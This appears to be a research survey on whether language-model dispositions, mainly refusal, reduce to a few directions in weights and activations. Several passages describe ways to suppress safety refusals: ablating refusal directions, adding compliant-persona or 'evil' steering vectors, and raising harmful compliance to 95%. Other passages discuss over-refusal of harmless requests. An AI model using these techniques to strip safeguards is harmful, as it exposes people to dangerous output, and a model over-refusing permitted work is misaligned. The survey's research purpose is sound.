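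Some of these pairs allow a rough comparison between general assistants and specialists in a skill. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the update that produced the assistant had a lower stable rank (5.1%) than the updates that produced the mathematics specialist (20.0%) and the coding specialist (19.1%), as the hypothesis predicts. At 0.5 billion parameters, the assistant's update had a higher stable rank (28.0%) than the coding specialist's (19.4%). Neither comparison is a fair test, because the specialists had trained for much longer.

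Rounding can distort such measurements. Developers usually release weights in a format that keeps only eight significant bits, which can erase small changes or add noise to them. In one released model's DPO stage, 39% of the weights had the same stored value before and after training, and Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from that stage.

The other problem is subtracting the wrong starting model. The obvious base for one OLMo 2 model turned out to be unrelated to it, with a cosine of 0.00 between their weights. The difference between their weights still had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the real update, so the stable rank alone would not have revealed the mistake.

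### Does an unchanged rank mean a superficial change?

A related argument is based on the rank of the weights themselves. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained Llama and Qwen3 models with their released assistants and found almost identical effective ranks. One matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

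Altaf reproduced the measurement and then added a random matrix, the same size as the real post-training update, to each weight matrix of the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 59.5% to 4–5%. Some of the damaged model's answers hit the length limit, but only 7–8% of the answers it finished were correct. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

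This is roughly what we should expect mathematically. Adding a matrix to *W* changes each singular value of *W* by at most the added matrix's largest singular value. In the seven assistants Altaf checked, the updates were only 1–13% of the size of the weights. An effective rank that barely changes therefore mostly means that the update was small, and even a small update can make a model useful or ruin it.

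In another version of the test, Altaf kept the real update's singular values but randomized their directions, and accuracy fell to 5.8%. The resulting matrix scores exactly the same as the real update on all five measures in the table. So no measure computed from an update's singular values alone can show whether the change was superficial or deep, or even whether the model still works.

Wu and colleagues also proposed improving assistants by shrinking the weakest directions of the update, using the update's effective rank as the cutoff. Because that rank is so close to its value for noise, the cutoff left 98.9% of the squared size of Qwen3-0.6B's update unchanged. Altaf found that the method had no measurable effect on GSM8K. On a science benchmark where Wu and colleagues had reported a five-point gain, Altaf measured a gain of less than one point, with a margin of error of about three.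 Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter, without a cutoff, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points.

Only the argument from effective rank failed, and its failure doesn't show that post-training is deep. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' evidence that post-training shortens the programs needed for good performance doesn't depend on rank, so it is unaffected.

### General training and mathematics in larger models

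Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured the updates in 12 families of post-trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their stable ranks, given here as numbers of directions, can be grouped by what the training was for:

| Stage | General assistance | Mathematics | Broad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a pretrained model | 20–156 | 11–64 | 82–382 |
| Preference training or RL after SFT | 20–27 | 11–24 | 26–89 |

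General assistance includes more dispositions than mathematics does, but its updates were no more concentrated. If anything, mathematics had the lower stable ranks.

The amount of training could account for most of the difference between reasoning and the rest. Updates for broad reasoning used the most directions, which looks like better evidence for the hypothesis, but they also came from the heaviest training runs. SFT for reasoning changed the weights by 8–29% of their size, while the other SFT runs changed them by at most 7%. Across all eleven SFT runs, the size of the update and its stable rank have a rank correlation of 0.84. Altaf saw the same tendency in a controlled setting, where training on more code raised the stable rank of the code update on both models.

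Qi and colleagues mainly studied a different split of each update. Using the pretrained matrix's singular directions, they separated the part that only strengthens or weakens existing directions from the part that recombines them or adds new ones. The first part did not account for most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Without it, models stayed within 4.3 points of the mathematics scores they had with the full update in 24 of the 25 cases where training had helped.

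This result should also be compared with a noise baseline. In a square matrix with *r* rows, only the *r* diagonal entries out of *r*² correspond to rescaling, so a random update would have just 1/*r* of its squared size there. In most of the models, the rescaling part made up about 1% of the update or less, and removing such a small part might do no harm regardless of what it contained.

Only two models had a substantial rescaling part. For comparison, Qi and colleagues removed a random part of the same size from each instead. One model lost 4.3 points without the rescaling and 15.2 without the random part, so rescaling mattered less than its size suggested. The other lost 20.3 points without the rescaling and 5.0 without the random part. That model had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1, and without the rescaling it kept reconsidering its answers, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times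 per answer, up from 46. Rescaling existing directions evidently isn't how most of these models improved at mathematics, but it helped determine when this one stopped reasoning.

### Preference training as a shift along one vector

A weight change can have high rank and still move the activations mostly along one line. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO does this. Their derivation starts at the last layer, where a model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its activation *h* with a vector *e* for that token. The difference in score between a preferred token *w* and a rejected token *l* is

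h · e_w − h · e_l = h · (e_w − e_l)

To widen this gap, training should push *h* along the fixed vector e_w − e_l, whatever the prompt.

The vector is fixed for each pair of tokens but differs between pairs. Preferring "Sorry" to "Sure" pushes along a different direction than preferring "7" to "8". Answers also contain many tokens, and once two answers diverge, the model computes different activations for each. The derivation therefore leads to a single direction only if most preference pairs push the same way. It would also apply to pairs of right and wrong algebra solutions, so it gives no reason to expect dispositions to differ from skills.

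Stronger evidence comes from Raina and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two collections of human preferences and measured how the last-layer activation shifted for each prompt. The shifts mostly had cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average, and the second singular value of the matrix of shifts was typically less than a tenth of the first. Adding a moderate amount of the preference vector to the original model's activations improved the model's alignment ratings and lowered its toxicity, but larger amounts made the text drift from what the user had asked.

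A cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 means that 85–92% of each shift's squared length lies along the average direction. The remaining 8–15% could still be important, because it includes everything about the shift's direction that depends on the prompt.

More seriously, a random weight change could produce similar cosines. Activations for different prompts often have a large component in common. A random matrix added to the weights maps this component to the same vector for every prompt and the rest to vectors that vary. If the common component makes up 88% of each activation's squared length, the shifts would have a cosine of about √0.88 = 0.94 with their average, which is in the range that Raina and colleagues found. This may not be the explanation, since the size of the common component in Llama-2-7B would have to be measured and real training passes through many layers. But without a control such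 as Altaf's half-swapped labels, high cosines are weak evidence that preferences in particular are one-dimensional.

The experiment in which Raina and colleagues added the vector is less open to this objection, because a random vector would be unlikely to improve a model's ratings. It supports the view that one direction can produce much of DPO's effect on average behavior. They also conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe, though their experiments didn't measure beliefs. The last layer is a poor place to look for beliefs anyway, because by then the model has done nearly all its computation.

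### Is there a separate place for safety?

A disposition such as refusing harmful requests would also be low-dimensional, in a sense, if it occupied its own small part of the weights. In an early study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated which parts of Llama-2-chat matter for refusals and which matter for ordinary tasks. They found that about 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but much less for other tasks. When they divided the weight matrices into directions instead, the figure was about 2.5% of the ranks.

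These percentages exclude everything Wei and colleagues identified as important to ordinary tasks, so they don't measure all that refusal depends on. Removing the direction that mattered most for refusals also cut average accuracy on six general benchmarks from 58% to 38%, which is about what guessing would give. Wei and colleagues made no similar estimate for a skill such as algebra, which might depend on an equally small share of the weights once one excludes whatever it has in common with other tasks.

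Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. They took the strongest directions of the update that had turned each pretrained model into an aligned one. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each new update lay along those directions. The share was about the same for both kinds of data and no larger than for random directions.

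The alignment directions still had an unusually strong effect. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the mathematics update that lay along them, it improved mathematics performance more than an equally large part along random directions did. Likewise, the part of the harmful update along the alignment directions increased harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions. The model's behavior therefore seems to change easily along these directions, whether the change is beneficial or harmful. Filtering them out of an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers reduced harmfulness but also lowered mathematics scores.

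They also compared the updates with one another. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should have overlapped the most, since they change the same behavior in opposite directions. When the starting point was a model tuned only for safety, the strongest overlap was between safety and mathematics. The results were similar when the safety tuning used DPO.

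The results of Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues appear to conflict because the two studies asked different questions. Wei and colleagues searched one family of finished models for anything refusal didn't share with other tasks, and found a small amount. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the strongest directions of training updates and found that safety and general ability shared them. In both studies, the directions that mattered most for safety also mattered for general ability.

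Ponkshe and colleagues extended their conclusion to activations, where it is weaker. They compared the subspaces that activations span on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts, and the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics. But two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose activations on harmful and harmless prompts vary freely along the same 99 directions, but on one more direction every harmful prompt is at +1 and every harmless one is at −1. Both groups span the same 100-dimensional subspace, yet the last direction separates them perfectly. So overlapping subspaces are compatible with a single direction that controls refusal.

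## Refusal, the most studied case

Researchers have directly tested whether a single direction controls refusal, a question that overlapping subspaces leave open. They change a model's activations and check whether it still refuses. They have run such tests far more often for refusal than for any other disposition. The first results suggested that refusal is one-dimensional, but several later ones seem to contradict them.

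### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones, at each layer and several token positions. They kept the resulting direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. Ablating that direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including, in one case, a request to list the benefits of yoga.

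The models' scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed. Scores consistently fell only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The result also seems to extend beyond transformers, the standard design for language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into a model of a different design, where the direction still controls refusal.

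So one direction passes both parts of the steering test. But it was chosen as the best of many candidates, so the result shows that one direction is enough without ruling out others. Arditi and colleagues also say the direction's meaning is unclear, since it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. In Llama-2 models, ablation removed far fewer refusals when the prompt included the developer's default instructions, which tell the model to be safe. The content of those instructions didn't fully explain the difference, but the difference was an early sign that refusal can have more than one source.

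### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They optimized each direction to induce refusal when added, suppress it when ablated, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average, so part of that side effect came from how Arditi and colleagues had found their direction.

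They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone of dimension *N* contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the *b*'s are perpendicular unit vectors. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the dimension grew, the least effective directions in the cone got worse, and this happened faster in smaller models.

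A single mechanism could produce a five-dimensional cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation lies far enough along one direction *v*. Adding any vector with a positive cosine to *v* then makes refusal more likely. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *v*, and every direction in the cone between them has a cosine at least that high. With *N* vectors the cosine is 1/√N, so control weakens as the cone gains dimensions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. Ablation is harder to explain this way. If an activation lies along *v*, ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.45 removes only a fifth of the activation's component along *v*, which would prevent refusal only if the model was already close to complying.

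Different refusal directions may also belong to different stages of the same computation. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference of means. Ablating one of these directions doesn't change the component along the other at the same layer, but they found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. This could happen if a later layer adds the component along the ablated direction to the component along the other.

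Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to satisfy this condition and found several that still suppressed refusal much better than random directions, although each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together suppressed refusal more than ablating one. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, because neither a shared component nor a shared chain of stages would explain it. However, the training enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt, and it optimized every direction toward the same target answers, which they had produced by steering with the difference of means.

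### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, questions that treat the model as human, and requests too incomplete to answer. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular.

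Steering along these different directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Joad and colleagues used 200 requests, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each of their three models refused half of each group before steering. At the strengths in their main results, most directions raised the refusal rates for both groups above 90%. This alone is weak evidence that the directions have similar effects, because any directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will produce similar rates. But they also report a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing benign ones at lower strengths, with the non-safety directions taking effect slightly more gradually.

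None of the directions made the models better at choosing what to refuse. The share of requests handled correctly was 50% before steering and between 47.5% and 53.5% afterward. As in the parity example, the directions controlled the output but not the rule that determines it. The wording did vary between directions. The direction from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it is an AI, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

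The directions differed more when ablated. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating a direction computed from a single category reversed at most 14% of refusals across all 11 categories, while ablating one computed from a mixture of the categories reversed 81%. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 14–39% and 70%.

A simple calculation suggests why the mixture worked so much better. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part unique to that category, and that all these parts are perpendicular and equally long. Any two categories' directions then have a cosine of 0.5, as in the data. Ablating one category's direction removes only half of an activation that lies along the shared part. Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes 92% of it, because the unique parts mostly average out.

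Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions share using sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. They found a small set of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to certain topics or styles, which fits the calculation.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the others. They report that ablating the general safety direction removed most safety refusals and left 30–50% of the non-safety ones, but in the pooled test the same direction reversed only 2–14% of refusals, depending on the model. The comparison between single and mixed directions may therefore depend heavily on the choice of layer and test set.

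### Refusing harmless requests by mistake

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model refuses to translate a sentence about chlorine gas. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared over-refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. The over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction. It also took more principal components (the directions along which data vary most) to account for 80% of the variance in activations on over-refused requests.

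The number of components measures how much the requests differ from one another, including in task and topic. This can be very different from the number of directions that control whether the model refuses them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B was among the 10% of directions with the least variance, so a method that looks for the largest sources of variance could miss it completely. The sample was also small, with 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

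The interventions by Maskey and colleagues are more informative. Ablating the ordinary refusal direction lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it lowered refusal of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. Steering differently for each task eliminated over-refusal but still cut refusal of harmful requests to 30%, less than half the original rate. So over-refusal depends partly on the same direction as ordinary refusal, but correcting it selectively requires information about the task. These figures come from single runs.

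### Safety refusal and refusal on instruction

Wang and colleagues directly measured steering dimensionality for two kinds of refusal. Safety training produces the first, which is the refusal of harmful requests. The second is refusal in general contexts, such as when a model declines to explain nuclear fusion because it was instructed to refuse everything.

In symbols, their definition of steering dimensionality *t* requires

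S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

where S(k) is the share of answers that show the intended change and remain coherent when one steers with *k* directions, scored separately for addition and ablation. The score at *t* must also be high enough to count as reliable control, since a useless set of directions would level off too.

Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For safety refusal, they subtracted activations on 200 harmless requests from those on 200 harmful ones. For general refusal, they paired each of 200 harmless questions with a refusal and a compliant answer, then subtracted the activations at the end of the compliant answer from those at the end of the refusal. They extracted the main directions from each set of differences using three methods: clustering, singular value decomposition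 (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA).

They tested addition on 50 harmless questions and ablation on four sets of 50 requests:

| Requests | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Harmful | None |
| Harmful | Refuse harmful requests |
| Harmful | Refuse everything |
| Harmless | Refuse everything |

A single direction was enough to steer safety refusal in both models. It induced refusal nearly as well as five directions did, and ablating it suppressed refusal in the first two sets. All three extraction methods worked on Qwen, so quite different directions can give similar control. On Llama, only PCA failed, probably because it first subtracts the average difference, which is the direction Arditi and colleagues used.

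Ablating the safety directions did little to stop models from refusing when instructed to refuse everything. The directions for general refusal didn't work reliably either, even with five dimensions. In Llama, their effect mostly leveled off at three dimensions with clustering, yet ablating them failed on all four sets. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made many answers incoherent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these five-dimensional subspaces don't control it. The safety directions came from activations before the model had answered, while the general ones came from the end of a finished answer. By then the activations may mostly reflect that the text was a refusal, and a direction that detects refusals doesn't necessarily cause them. The ablation also covered only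 the middle third of the layers. A fairer test would compare activations on the same questions with and without the instruction to refuse, taken before the answer begins.

Instructed refusal is also probably not the same disposition. A model told to refuse is following an instruction, so suppressing the refusal means making it disobey. If the model follows "refuse everything" using the same mechanisms as "answer in French", there may be no low-dimensional refusal mechanism for ablation to remove. The contrast would then be partly between a disposition and the ability to follow arbitrary instructions, which fits the hypothesis better than it contradicts it.

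### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

Most of these findings are compatible if refusal has several stages. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) describes three: the early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and the later layers turn it into text. Many features can feed into that one direction, as ten bits fed into one coordinate in the parity example.

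The researchers looked for these features in Gemma 2-2B by measuring which early activations would most increase the later refusal signal. For a question about hugging, the most influential features concerned sexual content and violence. They included infectious disease for a question about a laboratory experiment, and scams for a question about getting a client to pay. The model originally answered all three questions. When the researchers added one of these features, it refused and gave a matching reason. For instance, adding the scam feature made it say that it could not help with scamming people. The study covered only these three questions, which the researchers wrote to be near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

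Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at the end of the full prompt. Adding either one makes a model refuse. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

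This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, and the refusal direction could have made that word more likely whatever the model judged. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, as expected if many kinds of detection feed a common output.

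*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same separation in a multilingual model. The model's middle layers detect harm along similar directions in English and several Indian languages, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95. The change in activations that accompanies refusal is almost perpendicular to these directions and grows much larger in later layers. A model can therefore recognize harm equally well in two languages but refuse less often in one of them.

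Refusal may draw on only a limited part of a model's moral knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson identified a three-dimensional subspace in OLMo-3 that separates moral from neutral text, then swapped increasingly large parts of it between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping larger parts had more effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once it matched that of a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the subspace. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments stayed about the same (73% and 75%). However, these results come from a single model with a low initial refusal rate, and in a similar test, refusal in Llama did respond to broader moral content.

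The same study helps with a question the theory of personas leaves open, whether post-training selects refusal or builds it. OLMo-3's moral subspace was almost complete by the end of pretraining. But the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction, about twice the level expected by chance. Post-training seems to have built much of the final refusal direction, though Joad and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models already refuse quite often. If the model can already detect harm, training may only need to connect this ability to an output, which would help explain why rank-one adapters are enough to teach refusal.

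This supports the strong hypothesis for the expression of safety refusal, since one direction can induce and suppress it. The support doesn't extend to how a model decides when to refuse, which depends on detecting many kinds of harm and distinguishing them from harmless requests that look similar. That decision isn't known to be low-dimensional and looks much more like a capability.

### Persona acts on refusal

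The character a model is playing can also override its refusals. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed how safety training changed Llama 3 8B's activations. It found one dominant direction for refusal and several smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions could strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed, which would have a cosine of −1. Adding the persona direction reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2%, and Qwen's from 69% to 32%. The fall in Llama overstates how compliant the model became, because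 56% of its answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal in Llama while still adding the persona direction. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer barely helped, but adding it at two later layers brought refusals back to 66%. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but the persona prevents it from reaching the output. The persona is thus "upstream" of refusal in the sense that it controls whether the model expresses refusal, although it acts after the layer where the refusal signal forms.

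Their main evidence is that ablating the persona direction restored refusal to 97%, but they ablated it at the same layer where they had added it, which undid the addition. Ablating at later layers is a better test. Two layers on, ablating the persona direction restored refusal to 86%, while ablating a random direction left it at 2%. Even this could mean only that the added vector had to persist for a few layers to take effect. It doesn't show that, without steering, the model's own persona normally determines whether it refuses.

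*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer, because it set the persona with a prompt. Under an evil persona, steering along a preference direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%. Compliance reached only 45% with the same steering under the ordinary Assistant persona. The study attributes the rise under the evil persona to a shift in character, since steering also made the model sound more evil on questions it had no reason to refuse. But the Assistant complied with nearly half of the harmful requests without sounding any more evil, so the direction must also weaken refusal in some way that doesn't depend on a change of character.

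## Steering other traits and skills: where one vector works and where it fails

Refusal may be an unusually favorable case for the strong hypothesis. Researchers have also tried to steer language models toward flattery, neuroticism, talking like a pirate and better mathematics, usually with one vector at a time. The results vary widely, and the targets that are hard to steer include traits as well as skills.

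### Vectors from contrasting examples

The standard method, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference in activations between matched examples, such as the same question with a flattering answer and with a candid one. Irrelevant features, such as the topic, cancel within each pair or mostly average out across pairs.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues adapted this method to build persona vectors from a plain description of a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes how the model answers questions first with instructions to show the trait and then with instructions not to. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two sets of answers. So the method works only for traits that the model can and will act out on request.

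### Fifty behaviors in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 200 examples per behavior and steered at the model's 15th layer. For comparison, they also prompted the model directly, by telling it who or what to be. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the target:

| Type of behavior | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
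|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For a fifth type, rules of style, steering produced double spacing effectively but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

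Steered answers were also less relevant to the question than prompted ones (an average of 44.0 versus about 80) and less coherent (49.3 versus about 88). The steering averages seem to include runs with very strong steering, so they may exaggerate the damage at the best strength.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's internal dispositions but can't supply knowledge. Their results don't support this conclusion well, though it is close to the hypothesis that dispositions have few dimensions and knowledge has many. When prompted, Llama scored 89.1 on public figures such as Marie Curie, so it already had the knowledge it needed. The vector failed to bring out that knowledge, which is different from failing to add new knowledge.

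The archetypes are a bigger problem for the theory. Bas and Novak count them as dependent on knowledge because a pirate, for example, has a distinct vocabulary. But being a vegan advocate is largely a matter of attitude, and a model needs little knowledge to write in capitals. If we count every target that resists steering as dependent on knowledge, no result could disprove the theory.

The paper's results also seem to conflict with each other. When steering strength was varied, archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits did. The traits' peak can't be lower than their average of 90.8, so if both analyses used the same runs, the archetypes peaked above 90.8. That would beat prompting, and it would mean the archetypes scored low in the table because of the strength chosen.

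Another possibility is that one vector works when the same push is useful whatever the question. An anxious tone suits almost any answer, but playing Marie Curie requires different facts for a question about her childhood than for one about radium. This fits the finding in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt's effect varies from token to token. However, it doesn't explain the capitals result. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, which may have been the wrong one for some behaviors.

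### Traits the model already shows

Steering did well on personality traits in that comparison, but it was compared with prompting, not with the unsteered model. Chat assistants already tend to be agreeable and conscientious, so a high score on those traits is weak evidence that the vector did anything.

Zeng and colleagues measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with and without steering, and sorted them into three groups. A trait is "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 and steering adds at most 10 points. It is "steerable" if the unsteered model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is "intractable" if steering adds less than 10 points or if the researchers can't build a vector for it.

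| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Schoolteacher's manner | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent's working style | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits were mostly ones developers want, such as empathy, patience and resourcefulness. The most steerable traits included exaggeration, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged ten of the clinician traits undesirable, and none of the ten was natural in either model.

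Zeng and colleagues infer that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults and not on the defaults themselves, but this follows partly from the scoring. If a model already scores 95 for empathy, steering can add at most five points, so empathy counts as natural however easily a vector could change it. Testing whether a direction controls empathy would require steering the model to be less empathetic. The audit tried to induce each trait but never to suppress it, so it did only half of the testing that steering dimensionality requires.

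A trait can also be called "intractable" only because examples of it are missing. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so the usual method had nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead took an "evil" vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. When they added it to the original model, the average evil score reached 61.6. The answers varied widely because the model's written reasoning sometimes identified that the answer was becoming harmful and changed course. A direction for the trait evidently existed, even though the usual method couldn't find it.

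### When the examples disagree

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. In Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat usually made the target answer more likely on average, but they made it less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behavior.

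Two measurements predicted which behaviors were reliable. One was how closely the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in the same direction as their average. The other was how well the positive and negative examples separated along that direction, relative to their spread. The spread seems to matter, because Bas and Novak found no relationship between steering success and a measure of separation that ignored it (r = −0.05).

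Braun's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of each difference the steering vector captures. The vector is the mean of the differences, so their average component along it equals its length. For the most reliable behaviors, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, so its cosine with the vector was about 1/2 and only about a quarter of its squared length lay along the vector. For the least reliable behaviors, a typical difference was over four times as long as the vector, so that share was 6% or less.

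Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of the unreliable behaviors. The differences may be scattered because these behaviors have several directions, which would be evidence against the strong hypothesis for them, or because the differences include irrelevant variation. If a behavior came in ten unrelated forms, each with its own perpendicular direction, the cosine between each difference and the average would be 1/√10, or 0.32. A behavior with one direction would give the same cosine if irrelevant variation made up 90% of each difference's squared length. Some of the variation here must be irrelevant, since the two examples in a pair ended in different answer tokens, such as "A" and "B". Telling the two causes apart would require adding more directions and checking whether control improves, as Wang and colleagues did for refusal.

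### One direction, found in different ways

When a vector fails, a different vector may still work. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Most of the concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, were narrower than dispositions. A model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

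Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615, and the difference of means, the usual steering vector, 0.239. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained to both detect the concept and produce it scored 0.543. Both vectors add one constant direction at one layer, so more than half of the gap between the usual vector and LoRA came from how the researchers found the direction, not from using only one. Training did not always help, since a vector trained only to make the example answers more likely scored 0.026.

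How researchers apply a direction also matters. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to suppress refusal and reduce bias and hallucination. Refusal was the easiest to change, but only with the two methods that ablate a direction. The three that add one had much less effect, so a researcher who had tried only addition might have concluded that no single direction controls refusal. It was hardest to stop models from inventing answers to factual questions, probably because success depends on what information the model has about each question.

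### How far one can steer before skills suffer

If dispositions had a few directions separate from those that skills use, steering them should leave skills intact. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested how far steering can shift behavior when the damage to skills is limited. Raj steered seven behaviors up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, Raj chose the strength that moved the behavior furthest while keeping the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The chosen vectors then had to pass again on new questions.

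With a limit of 1 point, not steering was the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 vectors passed the second test. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 vectors passed, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did. The 1-point limit may make steering look more harmful than it is, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. If a vector changed the answers to 4% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse, the net loss would be zero, but the lower end of the interval would be about −1 point.

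On average, the vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length moved it by almost nothing, so the shift was not just a result of disturbing the models. But with the 3-point limit, accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, which was not one of the three benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average. That figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. Multi-step reasoning may be more fragile because an error in any step can spoil the answer.

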